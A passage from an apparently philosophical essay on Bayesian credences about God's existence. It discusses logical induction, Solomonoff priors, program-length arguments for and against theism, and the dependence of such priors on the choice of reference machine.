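Chalmers would prefer to spread credences over centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular individual and time marked. The markings are needed because a person who knew every objective fact about a perfectly symmetrical universe might still not know which of two identical twins he was.

This only works if there are enough centred worlds to hold all of the agent's credence. In a counterexample from Chalmers, an omniscient being exists necessarily, but an agent can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that there is no such being. Every centred world contains the being, so none can hold that 0.5. Chalmers proposes adding scenarios, which are complete ways things might be that need not be metaphysically possible. One could build them from sentences, taking the largest sets that cannot be shown to be inconsistent a priori, meaning by reasoning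 without observation. The bottom or the top row of the table above consists of such scenarios, depending on whether God exists.

However, Chalmers does not think the remedy is needed. He denies that there are "strong necessities", truths that hold in every centred world but that a priori reasoning could never establish. "Water is H₂O" is not one of them, because in some centred worlds the clear liquid in the rivers around the marked individual is something else. Those worlds represent the possibility that a chemist is trying to rule out. But if an all-knowing being exists in every world, no centred world can represent its absence.

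If Chalmers is right about this and an ideal agent can work out that he is, the agent will be certain whether N is true. If it can find nothing wrong with a complete description of a godless world, however long it reasons, then such a world is possible, so God does not exist in every world and N is false. If every such description is inconsistent, the agent has established by reasoning alone that God exists. In Chalmers's framework, an ideal agent can therefore have a credence of 0.3 in N only if there can be strong necessities, or if the agent cannot rule them out.

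Some theists have to accept something like a strong necessity anyway. Thomas Aquinas held that God's existence is self-evident in itself but not to human beings, who do not know his essence and must argue from his effects. On this view, people lack information about God that more powerful reasoning would not necessarily supply.

### Whether reasoning alone would settle the question

An ideal agent is certain of all logical truths. In the narrow sense, these are sentences that are true because of their logical form, such as "either it is raining or it isn't", and "God exists" is not one of them. But an agent with unlimited powers of reasoning could presumably also work out whatever follows from its own concepts, so whether it may be unsure of N depends on whether N or its negation follows from them.

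An ideal agent might find a proof that God exists. The modal ontological argument is valid in S5, but it needs the premise that God is possible, which logic alone does not establish. The agent might instead find a contradiction in the idea of God. A possible example is the old puzzle about whether an all-powerful being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift. Most theists think this puzzle has an answer, but if some contradiction survived every attempt to repair the definition, the agent would have a credence of 0 that such a God exists. If there is neither a proof nor a disproof, unlimited reasoning does not settle the matter, and the agent may have an intermediate credence.

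A limited agent can be unsure whether there is an a priori proof of God's existence, a disproof or neither. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that there is a proof, 0.3 that there is a disproof and 0.6 that there is neither. Conditional on there being neither, their credence that God exists is 0.4. Their overall credence that God exists should then be 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.34. They think there is a 40% chance that an ideal agent would be certain whether God exists, but that is no reason for them to be certain.

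Richard Swinburne avoids the problem by denying that God's existence is logically necessary. He holds that "there is no God" contains no contradiction, so conceptual analysis could not refute it. On his view, God is necessary in a weaker sense, in that he is everlasting, uncaused and does not depend on anything else for his existence. Swinburne therefore argues for God's existence probabilistically, from evidence such as the orderliness of nature. If godless worlds are metaphysically possible as well as free of contradiction, an intermediate credence in such a God is coherent even by Almeida's standard. However, this view leaves God's existence without further explanation, and many classical theists would deny that a being who might not have existed is God.

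Even if an ideal agent would be certain about God, an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson makes it difficult to conclude that people should try to be. Eder's *Evidential Probabilities and Credences* reconstructs the argument. Suppose people's evidence makes it very likely that nobody is confident of some complicated logical truth. Adding a logical truth to a claim produces a logically equivalent claim, so "nobody is confident of it" is equivalent to "it is true, and nobody is confident of it". An ideal agent with the same evidence would have to be confident of both, but no agent can sensibly be confident of the second. Williamson concludes that a perfectly rational being could not have our evidence, since it would know about its own confidence.

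Eder thinks the argument needs more support and that Bayesians can avoid it, for instance by defining ideal credences as those a person ought to have. David Christensen holds that even an ideal agent may doubt its own logical abilities and so be less than certain of a logical truth, a view Eder calls controversial.

### Credences about unproved mathematics

Mathematicians have long worked without certainty about necessary truths. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about a function closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. Most specialists came to think it was true, but J. E. Littlewood, a leading number theorist of the twentieth century, believed it was false.

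On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, called it "Huge news, if true." Prediction markets were divided, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's article *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had reported that the code compiled without errors, and anyone who became more confident on hearing this was sensibly using an observation to update their credence in a necessary truth.

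An ideal Bayesian that accepts the axioms of mathematics could not update in this way, because it must be certain of all their consequences from the start. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this demand with one that a computer can meet. They imagine a reasoner that has a list of proved theorems, which grows every day. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence.

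Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits grow without limit. The possible profits and losses are those that would result from any assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the sentence has been proved, make another 50 cents every day forever. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

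The requirement is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. A bookmaker can win money from an ordinary Bayesian by knowing just one logical fact that the Bayesian doesn't. A logical inductor may lose some bets of this kind, as long as no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount from it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy this criterion. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader does not want to buy or sell. It combines the traders into a single large one, including more of them each day, and sets its prices to suit. The resulting credences are orderly in several ways:

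- The price of each sentence eventually settles towards a limit, and the limits obey the probability axioms. Every theorem ends up at 1 and every contradiction at 0.
- The reasoner learns patterns before it sees the proofs. If a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner comes to expect this of each new run long before the run finishes.
- If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a credence of about 0.1, which is the figure Bass thought sensible for the trillionth digit.

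Some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted from the reasoner's axioms, and their prices settle strictly between 0 and 1. If such a price fell towards 0, a trader with one dollar could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. No share could ever be proved worthless, so the trader's possible profit would have no limit.

This result helps defenders of graded credences about God. On the usual view, the truths of arithmetic are necessary. In the limit, the reasoner is certain of everything its axioms entail, but it still has an intermediate credence in each sentence they neither prove nor refute. Its credences form a probability distribution over all the complete, consistent extensions of its axioms, which play much the same role as Chalmers's scenarios. Logical omniscience is therefore compatible with an intermediate credence in a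 necessary truth. An agent that knew every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, would have no intermediate credences in those truths, but logical omniscience doesn't require that much knowledge.

### What carries over to theology

Logical induction shows that credences can be held to a standard even when nobody will ever learn the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences, neither of which can be proved, although it can be proved that at least one is true. Suppose a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A trader buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each, paying $5. Together the shares are worth at least $10, even though nobody can prove which ones pay. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that God exists and 0.3 that he doesn't is making the same mistake as the seller, and one can point it out without knowing whether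 God exists.

Theology has no counterpart to mathematics' growing list of theorems. The Lean and Mathlib communities had four agreed criteria: the hypothesis was correctly stated, the code compiled, it proved the stated hypothesis, and the proof was valid. Several independent programs checked the proof's validity. Philosophers could check the logic of an argument about God in much the same way, but they have no agreed way to check a premise such as "God is possible".

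One could give a logical inductor S5 and a definition of God as axioms. Its credence that God exists would then converge to 1 if "God is possible" were added as an axiom, or to 0 if "God possibly does not exist" were added. People who disagree about God would disagree about which axiom to add. With neither, and assuming the axioms don't settle the matter in some other way, the credence would approach a limit between 0 and 1, but the logical induction criterion does not determine that limit.

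The criterion also constrains prices only in the long run, so one could set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23 and it would still count as a logical inductor. A bad price for a provable sentence is eventually corrected when the proof arrives, but there may never be anything to correct a bad credence in God.

### Whether every open possibility needs some credence

If reasoning does not settle whether God exists, an ideal agent may have an intermediate credence. Some Bayesians would say that it must, because they accept regularity, the principle that no logically consistent proposition may have a credence of 0. Applied to epistemic possibilities, regularity means that an agent should never give credence 0 to something that might be true for all it can tell. So if N and its denial are both epistemically possible, the agent's credence in N must lie strictly between 0 and 1, which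 is the opposite of Almeida's conclusion.

One reason for regularity is that conditionalisation can never raise a credence of 0. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to papers by John Kemeny and Abner Shimony in 1955, is a weaker kind of Dutch book. An agent with a credence of 0 in God's existence should be willing to give away a ticket that pays $100 if God exists. The agent can't gain anything by doing so and might lose $100. Accepting a possible loss for no possible gain is less clearly irrational than accepting a certain loss.

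Regularity also conflicts with conditionalisation. An agent that learns it rained must lower its credence that it stayed dry to 0, although "it stayed dry" is logically consistent. Defenders of regularity can instead use Jeffrey conditionalisation, which allows evidence to change a credence without making the agent certain of anything.

Infinite sets of possibilities are a harder problem. In the standard counterexample, an agent has a credence of 0 that a coin is exactly fair. The same can happen with claims about God. Suppose an agent is sure that there is a creator and spreads its credence about the creator's power evenly over a scale from 0 (no power) to 1 (unlimited power). Its credence that the creator is all-powerful is then 0, although it has no argument against this.

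David Lewis proposed giving such possibilities an infinitesimal credence, which is greater than 0 but smaller than any positive real number. Alan Hájek objects that for any system of numbers used for credences, however rich, some set of possibilities is too large for every member to get a positive credence. He also points out that an agent may be unable to assign any probability to some sets of possibilities, and regularity does not fix this. In Hájek's view, two propositions with a credence of 0 need not be equally probable. For example, an agent can think it more probable that the coin is exactly fair than that a contradiction is true, while giving both a credence of 0.

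These objections show that a credence of 0 in an open possibility is not always a mistake, but they give no reason to assign 0 to God's existence. The agent's credence in an all-powerful creator was 0 only because it spread its credence evenly over the whole scale of power. It could instead have put 0.3 on unlimited power and spread the other 0.7 over lesser degrees. Both priors obey the axioms, so the agent needs some reason besides coherence to choose between them.

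## Using program length to set a prior for God

Solomonoff's prior would give the agent a reason to choose one coherent prior for God over another. It gives shorter programs more weight, so someone who could write "God exists" as a program, or as part of one, could calculate a prior from the program's length. The length of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen machine is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

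People who set priors by simplicity disagree widely about God. Some think God's prior probability is too small to be worth discussing. Others think that a God without limits is one of the simplest hypotheses, or that worlds with creators make up a sizeable share of the total prior probability.

### What an extra bit costs

Every extra bit in a program halves its weight. Nobody knows the real lengths, but suppose that a program for the laws of physics and the universe's starting state takes 1,000 bits, and that adding a god who watches over the universe takes another 100. The longer program then has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the shorter one, so the odds on the god are about 8 in 10³¹.

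A god can also come at the beginning of the program. Suppose a 400-bit rule specifies a creator who makes many worlds, and another 590 bits single out ours. The program doesn't need to list the laws of physics, because the creator's activity produces them, so its total length is 990 bits.

| Hypothesis | Invented length | Weight relative to the laws alone |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | 1,000 bits | 1 |
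| The laws of physics, plus a god | 1,100 bits | about 8 in 10³¹ |
| A creator whose activity produces the laws | 990 bits | 1,024 |

Adding a creator to a complete description of the universe makes the hypothesis less probable, but replacing part of the description with a creator can make it more probable.

Evidence can overcome even a 100-bit deficit. In the earlier village example, rain after the rite was three times as probable if the rain god existed. An agent that started 100 bits against the god's existence would think it more likely than not after 64 consecutive rites followed by rain.

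### Thor and Maxwell's equations

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for a tiny prior by comparing two explanations of lightning. One is that Thor is angry and throwing thunderbolts, and the other is Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. The Thor explanation is much shorter in English, and a child can follow it. But a short program can simulate Maxwell's equations, while simulating an intelligent, emotional mind would take an enormous one. People overlook this because they understand Thor using their own brain's machinery for anger, and they forget to count that machinery as part of the explanation.

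This is a good argument against putting Thor in the second row of the table, where the program has to describe his mind piece by piece. It is weaker against a god whose mind follows from a short rule, because a mind's complexity is different from the length of the shortest rule that specifies it. The digits of pi go on forever without repeating, but a program of a few lines will print as many as anyone wants. Human brains are also complicated, but a program for the whole universe needs no separate code for them if the laws of physics produce them through evolution.

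AIXI's definition fits on one line, but its behaviour would be more intelligent than any human's. Solomonoff's prior penalises a program for its length and not for the time or memory it uses, so a rule for vast intelligence can still have a relatively high prior. But AIXI pursues whatever reward its environment sends it, whereas the God of theism is morally perfect. A rule for God would have to specify what goodness is, unless goodness followed from the rest of the rule. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein thinks it would follow, because a being with no limits on its rationality would always be motivated to do the right thing. His argument works only if there are moral truths that reason alone can discover and that motivate anyone who discovers them.

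Omniscience causes a different difficulty, because no program of any length can reproduce the mind of an all-knowing God. Such a God would know whether each program eventually stops, and Turing proved that no program can work this out in every case. A Solomonoff-style agent can still consider a computable being whose observable actions match God's over any finite period, but that hypothesis is about observations, not omniscience.

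### Whether a God without limits is simple

Richard Swinburne reaches the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. According to Internet Infidels' *Revisiting Infinity*, Swinburne considers God simple because God's attributes are infinite, and infinite attributes are as simple as attributes can be. Theologians have long called God simple too, but largely to stress his unity and uniqueness. Swinburne compares a God of unlimited power with a particle of zero mass. A physicist who proposes a nonzero mass has to give a number and explain why the mass has that value, and Swinburne thinks a god with limited power raises the same problem.

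Swinburne's claim that an unlimited God is simpler than a limited one translates naturally into bits, though he does not measure simplicity that way himself. If the limit on a god's power is an arbitrary number with 20 binary digits, stating it takes about 20 bits. If the unlimited God needs no such number, his prior weight is about a million times that of each god with such a limit.

Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, defends Swinburne's conclusion but gives up some of his arguments. One of them is that people can understand infinity without understanding a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). The philosophers Jeremy Gwiazda and Herman Philipse reply that people can also understand a googolplex without understanding infinity, and Miller agrees. A large finite limit also need not take many bits to specify, because "10^(10^100)" is a short expression.

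Set theory also has infinities of different sizes, starting with the number of whole numbers and with no largest one. Miller sees no reason why God's knowledge should match the smallest infinity, and the larger ones take more mathematics to explain than a googolplex does. Swinburne could say instead that God's power has zero limits, since zero is a simple number. Miller finds this unsatisfying, because power seems more natural to measure than lack of power, and spreading credence evenly over one gives different results from spreading it evenly over the other.

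Swinburne also appeals to the history of science. Medieval thinkers held that light travels infinitely fast, and Newton held the same about gravity, although large finite speeds would have fitted the data about equally well. Gwiazda points out that many people at the time rejected an infinite speed of light, and that those who accepted it may have done so because they were reluctant to contradict Aristotle or admit that their measurements were imprecise. He adds that Swinburne elsewhere seems to treat 1 and infinity as equally simple. A god with one unit of power and one unit of knowledge would then be as simple as God, and might not face the problem of evil.

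Miller's own arguments use mathematics and scientific laws. The infinite sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... equals 2, which a short formula gives directly. The first 20 terms add up to about 1.999998, and the formula for that total needs an extra part for the number of terms. Miller puts more weight on scientists' preference for universal laws. "Knows every truth" has the form of such a law, unlike "knows every truth but these". Program length supports this comparison. A program that prints all 1,024 strings of 10 bits is very short, but one that leaves out a single arbitrary string needs about 10 more bits to identify it.

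These arguments compare the unlimited God with one limited god at a time. Mark Wynn objects that there is only one way to have every power but there are endless ways to lack some. Suppose the unlimited God takes 10 bits to specify and there are 4,096 limited gods that take 20 bits each. The unlimited God has a weight of 1/1,024. Each limited god has a weight of less than one in a million, but together they have a weight of 1/256, so some limited god or other is four times as probable as the unlimited God. Wynn already grants that the unlimited God is more probable than any single limited god, so arguments that show only this do not answer him.

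Another objection is that removing limits from a mind doesn't make it simpler. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* that a limit is the absence of some capability, so removing limits means adding capabilities. If removing limits made things simpler, a starship would be easier to build than a biplane, because engineers could start with an aircraft without limits and would have to add fewer limits to get the starship. The analogy is imperfect because ease of building is not the same as length of description. A program for a sphere of any size can be shorter than one for a sphere of an exact size. Alexander acknowledges in a footnote that capability and complexity go together in engineered or evolved things, and that a theist could say God is neither.

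Adelstein's case for a simple God depends on minds being different from aircraft. He is a dualist, so he thinks minds are a basic ingredient of the world and don't reduce to matter. An aircraft is an arrangement of parts, but if a mind is basic, it may make sense to ask what one would be like without limits. Alexander replies that even if consciousness is basic, computation is not. Strokes damage particular abilities depending on which part of the brain they affect, drugs and genes change how people think, and anaesthesia stops thought. Artificial neural networks compute in similar ways using only ordinary hardware. Unlimited consciousness would therefore not bring unlimited knowledge, and a description of God would have to specify that knowledge separately.

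Even if Swinburne is right, his principle only ranks gods against each other, and the prior for God also depends on how theism compares with atheism. Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, says that atheism appears more parsimonious because it involves fewer things and fewer kinds of thing, but asks whether this puts theism's prior at 0.49, 0.1 or lower. He also finds it hard to see how anyone could objectively translate "God exists" into a programming language.

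Miller still thinks that rough priors are possible, because most people are willing to say roughly how probable God's existence is given the evidence. Anyone who does this and also has a view about the strength of the evidence is committed to a prior. Someone who thinks God's existence is 50% likely given the evidence, and that the evidence is 10 times as probable if God exists as if he doesn't, must have a prior of 1/11, or about 0.09. People who refuse to give such a prior should be just as unwilling to give the 50%.

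### Programs that produce creators

Will Newsome, a contributor to the rationality forum LessWrong, replied to Yudkowsky that giving theism a low prior is an abuse of algorithmic probability. He agreed that gods are a poor explanation of particular events, since specifying a god's choice to have a messiah crucified, for example, would take many bits. But he thought this objection didn't apply to the universe as a whole, which might be a simulation run by a superintelligence. If the superintelligence developed inside another universe with short laws, the program needs to contain only those laws, not separate code for the superintelligence's mind.

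According to later arguments on the forum, this requires universes with shorter laws than ours in which intelligent beings appear, gain control of some of the matter and use it to simulate us. Suppose they control a millionth of their universe and devote a millionth of that to simulating ours. A random point in their universe then has about a 1 in 10¹² chance of falling within the simulation, and it takes about 40 bits to single out something that rare. On these invented figures, the creators are as probable as our laws alone if their laws are 40 bits shorter than ours, and about 1,000 times as probable if their laws are 50 bits shorter.

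The beings must also have an efficient way of choosing our laws. If they tried every possible set of laws in turn, a short program could do the same search without them, and they would add nothing to the explanation. Nobody knows whether any universe meets these conditions. A prior that penalizes running time as well as program length would also count against creators, because simulating our universe inside another means computing both.

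The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Great Programmer who makes every computable universe. *God as Absolute Machine* (Blondé, 2025) summarises the idea, in which the Great Programmer runs one program that computes all the others. A computer can do this by running the first program for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on, so that programs that never stop don't hold up the rest. The instructions are very short, and our universe is among the results if it is computable.

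Solomonoff's measure, however, gives the Great Programmer hypothesis no advantage. An agent predicting what it will see next must know which of the computed universes it is in, and identifying one whose program is 1,000 bits long takes about 1,000 bits. The total is slightly more than the 1,000 bits needed to specify that universe on its own. The procedure also doesn't need a programmer with thoughts or intentions.

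Blondé objects that if every program is equally likely to be ours, our program will never start running within a finite time, because any finite number of programs is a vanishing share of an infinite list. Taking the first program compatible with our existence does not help, since it might produce a small, low-resolution universe, or only a single mind barely intelligent enough to count as us. The first objection does not apply to Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs unequally so that their total weight is finite.

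The physicist Max Tegmark proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically, including our universe, so no programmer is needed. Alexander, in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, adds a weighting by simplicity, so that most observers live in universes with short laws. He argues that this accounts for the main facts that theists use God to explain. Nobody has to fine-tune the constants of physics for life, because observers exist only in the structures that allow them. The laws are simple enough for people to discover because structures with simple laws carry most of the weight. Alexander says the one hole in the theory is the choice of programming language for measuring simplicity. He thinks theism is no better off, since theists have to define "good" and "powerful", and may also need an objective measure of simplicity.

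### From a creator to the God of one religion

An argument for creators in general is at best a small part of an argument for any religion. The simulators in the forum arguments might be indifferent to us, or long dead. Each further claim about a creator multiplies the prior by the probability of that claim given everything already assumed. Miller gives the rule for adding a doctrine to theism:

P(theism and the doctrine) = P(theism) × P(the doctrine, given theism)

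Suppose the probability of an afterlife is 0.8 given theism, and the probability that God becomes human is 0.1 given theism and an afterlife. The prior for all three together is then 0.08 times the prior for theism, which is equivalent to adding about 3.6 bits to the program. If nothing else in the hypothesis makes one person more likely than another, specifying which person God became adds about 37 more bits, because about 100 billion people have lived.

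A doctrine that follows from theism doesn't lower the prior of a religion that includes it. So arguments that it would be fitting, or even necessary, for God to become human matter to the prior for Christianity, even though they don't appeal to historical evidence. Detailed religions also make more specific predictions, so evidence can in principle raise their probability by more. Miller adds that believers don't need every detail of their religion to be jointly probable, only its essential claims.

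### Choosing a machine that makes God simple

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. On the machine used so far, U, the laws of physics take 1,000 bits and the laws plus a god take 1,100. We can build a second machine, V, that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, V runs a built-in program for the laws plus a god. If it is 1, V passes the rest of the input to a built-in copy of U.

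V is also a universal machine, since it can run every program that U can. On V, the god hypothesis takes 1 bit and the laws alone take 1,001, so the odds go from about 10³⁰ to 1 against the god to about 10³⁰¹ to 1 in favour. An atheist could build a machine on which the laws alone take 1 bit and the god hypothesis takes 1,101.

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior respond with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

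|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on U, and K_V(x) is the length of the shortest one on V. The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run code written for another. Putting an interpreter for U in front of a program for U makes it run on V, so no object costs more on V than it does on U plus the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

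The theorem holds for the two machines above. V needs 1 extra bit to run a program for U, but U needs an interpreter of roughly 1,100 bits to imitate V, because the interpreter has to contain the god program. The constant c is therefore roughly 1,100, so the theorem allows the 1,099-bit difference in program length for the god hypothesis. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and let the observed sequence keep growing, the theorem guarantees that the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. But if we fix the sequence and then choose two machines, he says, the difference in its complexity "can be literally anything".

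A constant of 1,100 bits hardly matters in a science that collects millions of independent measurements. If each measurement is twice as probable under one theory as under the other, a few thousand of them will make both agents confident of the same theory. But everything anyone will ever observe might favour the god by only 50 bits in total. The agent using U would then go from 100 bits against the god to 50 against, and the agent using V would go from 1,000 bits in favour to 1,050. Both would be almost certain, but of opposite conclusions. If the god makes no difference to what anyone observes, their disagreement does not shrink at all.

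Comparing how many bits each machine needs to imitate the other doesn't justify rejecting V as U with a god added. V needs only 1 bit to imitate U, while U needs over 1,000 to imitate V, but we can redesign V so that it passes input to U only after reading 1,200 ones in a row. The redesigned machine then needs 1,200 bits to imitate U, and U needs a little over 1,100 to imitate the redesigned machine, so each is complicated relative to the other.

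A dualist like Adelstein has a reason to choose a language with a short command for a mind, since he thinks minds are fundamental. A materialist who thinks minds are arrangements of neurons has a reason to reject such a language. The choice of language then depends on the same kind of metaphysical dispute that program length was supposed to settle.

### Whether more data would bring the machines into agreement

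*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) distinguishes "natural" machines from "gruesome" ones. The word "gruesome" refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. After ten zeros, an agent using a natural machine expects another zero, because "print 0 forever" is a shorter program than "print ten 0s and then 1s". On a gruesome machine the second program is shorter, so the agent expects a 1.

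Defenders reply that the choice of machine eventually makes no difference. Because each machine can run the other's programs with an interpreter, each agent's prior for any string is at least some fixed fraction of the other's. So neither agent gives probability 0 to anything the other thinks possible. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem then implies that, with probability 1, their predictions converge as they see the same data.

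The other standard complaint is that nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior. The usual reply is that people can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this conflicts with the earlier reply, which relies on the convergence theorem. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Two computable approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior rules out something another allows, the prior that allows it must give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Defenders could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would then be assuming in advance that those sequences never occur.

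Defenders of Solomonoff's prior must therefore either keep the incomputable prior, which preserves convergence but cannot guide any real reasoner, or use approximations, in which case the choice of machine may matter forever. A referee suggested that the agent's real credences could be Solomonoff's, with the approximation used only to calculate and report them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that any physical agent can have credences that no computer could produce.

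An ideal agent with unlimited computing power can keep the incomputable prior, so Neth's dilemma is a bigger problem for real people and machines than for ideal agents. But the theorem gives no bound on how long two ideal agents will take to agree, and it concerns what they expect to observe. Agents who agree about every future observation might still disagree about whether a god is responsible for what they observe.

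### What the preference for short programs adds

Sterkenburg gives reasons to doubt that the success of Solomonoff's method supports a low prior for complicated gods. Weighting programs by fair coin flips produces the same family of priors as listing all the hypotheses the method considers and giving each a positive weight by any computable rule, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. One such rule gives a weight of 1/2 to a hypothesis with a god in it, and some universal machine yields exactly the resulting prior. V is a crude example of such a machine.

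All these priors also have the same kind of guarantee. We can measure an agent's errors by its log loss, which adds 1 bit when an event it gave a probability of 1/2 happens, 2 bits when the probability was 1/4, and so on. If the agent gives a hypothesis a weight of w, its total loss will exceed that of someone who used the hypothesis from the start by at most −log₂ w bits. If a god hypothesis is true, an agent that gave it a weight of 2^−100 will have at most 100 extra bits of loss over its whole life, and an agent that gave it a weight of 1/2 will have at most 1.

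This guarantee makes a badly chosen prior less worrying, at least for an agent that cares only about prediction. But the method's success does not support giving God a small weight, because any positive weight puts a finite limit on the loss, whether or not shorter programs get more weight.

Solomonoff's defenders say that his prior can serve as a "gold standard" even if nobody can compute it, and that real methods would come closer to it as they considered more programs and ran them for longer. Sterkenburg replies that every computable method already counts as an approximation on some machine, because one can design a machine that runs only that method within the time and program length allowed. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

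Defenders can add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. Sterkenburg replies that every predictor favours short descriptions in some code, so this advice has no content until someone chooses a code. He allows that there may be good arguments for treating one machine as the most natural, and Rathmanner and Hutter have looked for some without reaching a firm conclusion. But he thinks any such argument would look like an ordinary assumption about what the world is like, which is what a universal prior was meant to avoid. Swinburne suggests that a concept is simpler if people can more readily observe whether it applies. To see whether something is green, people need only look at its colour, but to see whether it is grue, they must also know the time. This criterion favours green over grue, but it gives little help with a concept like omnipotence, which nobody can observe directly.

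An agent that is unsure which machine to use could average over several. If it gives 1% weight to a machine on which God's prior is 1%, its overall prior for God is at least 1 in 10,000, even if his prior is 8 in 10³¹ or less on every other machine. Averaging makes extremely small priors for God hard to defend, but also for any other being that somebody builds into a machine, and the agent cannot give 1% weight to more than a hundred machines. So it needs a prior over machines, which the invariance theorem doesn't provide.

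## The view that a universal predictor has no credences about metaphysics

Comparing the lengths of programs with and without a god assumes that some programs contain a god. One can reject that assumption and say that it was a mistake to look for a prior for God's existence, at least for an agent like Solomonoff's. Such an agent assigns probabilities to strings of observations. "God exists" is not a string of observations, so on this view the agent has no credence in it, high or low.

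### What the agent assigns probabilities to

Sterkenburg defines a predictor as a rule that takes the bits seen so far and returns a probability for each possible next bit. The agent's hypotheses can also be rules of this kind, so one can describe how the agent predicts and learns without mentioning a world that produces the bits.

The agent does have a credence in any claim that amounts to a set of possible observations. "A voice from the sky will announce tomorrow that God exists" is such a claim, given some way of recognising the voice in the agent's microphone data. The agent's credence in it is the total probability of all the observation strings in which the voice speaks. But this claim is not equivalent to the claim that God exists, since a voice might speak even if there is no God, and God might exist and stay silent.

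One participant in the LessWrong discussion *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* prefers to think that Solomonoff's method has no beliefs about the external universe, "only beliefs about future observations". The computer engineer Wei Dai treats the matter as unsettled. His list of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* includes what the method implies about whether our universe has a creator. One reply is that it implies nothing about whether we live in a simulation unless the simulators interfere with our universe. If they haven't yet but will, the answer depends on whether their universe is simpler than ours.

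### Two programs with the same output

Suppose only three programs exist. P simulates some people and prints what a camera in their world records. Q runs the same code and also stores a number for the state of each person's soul. It updates these numbers at every step, but no other part of the program reads them. R simulates a world with different physics and no souls.

| Program | Length | Prints | Weight | Share at the start | Share after seeing 11 |
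|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: people without souls | 2 bits | 1101… | 4/16 | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| Q: the same people with idle souls | 4 bits | 1101… | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| R: different physics, no souls | 3 bits | 1001… | 2/16 | 2/7 | 0 |

P starts out four times as probable as Q and stays that way. Evidence multiplies the ratio of their weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it, which is always 1 because those probabilities are equal. Q's share rises from 1/7 to 1/5 only because the second bit ruled out R. If R had also had a twin with idle souls and a quarter of its weight, the total share for souls would have been 1/5 throughout.

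If a single program that prints 1101… and has a weight of 5/16 replaces P and Q, the agent still expects another 1 with probability 5/7 after the first bit, and all its later predictions stay the same. AIXI would also act the same, because worlds that differ only in souls that have no observable effects give the same rewards.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives two equivalent definitions of Solomonoff's prior. The first adds up the weights of programs. The second averages over probability distributions on strings, so each hypothesis is an assignment of probabilities to observations, and P and Q are the same hypothesis because they assign the same probabilities. If a supposed credence in souls depends on which of two equivalent definitions is used, it does not seem to be a belief of the agent.

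### Reading a program as a description of a world

A realist about programs replies that P and Q describe different worlds, even though they look the same from inside. In *Solomonoff's solipsism*, another LessWrong discussion, the opening post claims that Solomonoff induction gives zero probability to anything existing beyond one's own stream of observations. Several replies distinguish the stream from the model that predicts it. A model could include laws of physics, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with a particular sensor. It could describe an eternal universe and still predict that the observations will stop tomorrow because the sensor is about to break.

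On this reading, the agent's final share of 1/5 for Q is its credence in idle souls. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives this reading a basis by assuming that our world is computed by a program drawn at random. If so, one particular program is running, and the weights are probabilities about which one it is. But this is a substantial assumption about the world, which prediction alone can't confirm. *What does it mean to say that one programme is more probable* raises the question of why a method designed only to predict observations should correspond to reality at all.

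Even if we grant the assumption, we need a rule for deciding which programs count as containing a soul:

credence in souls = (weight of surviving programs that count as containing souls) / (weight of all surviving programs)

Here are three possible rules for the example, applied after the agent has seen 11:

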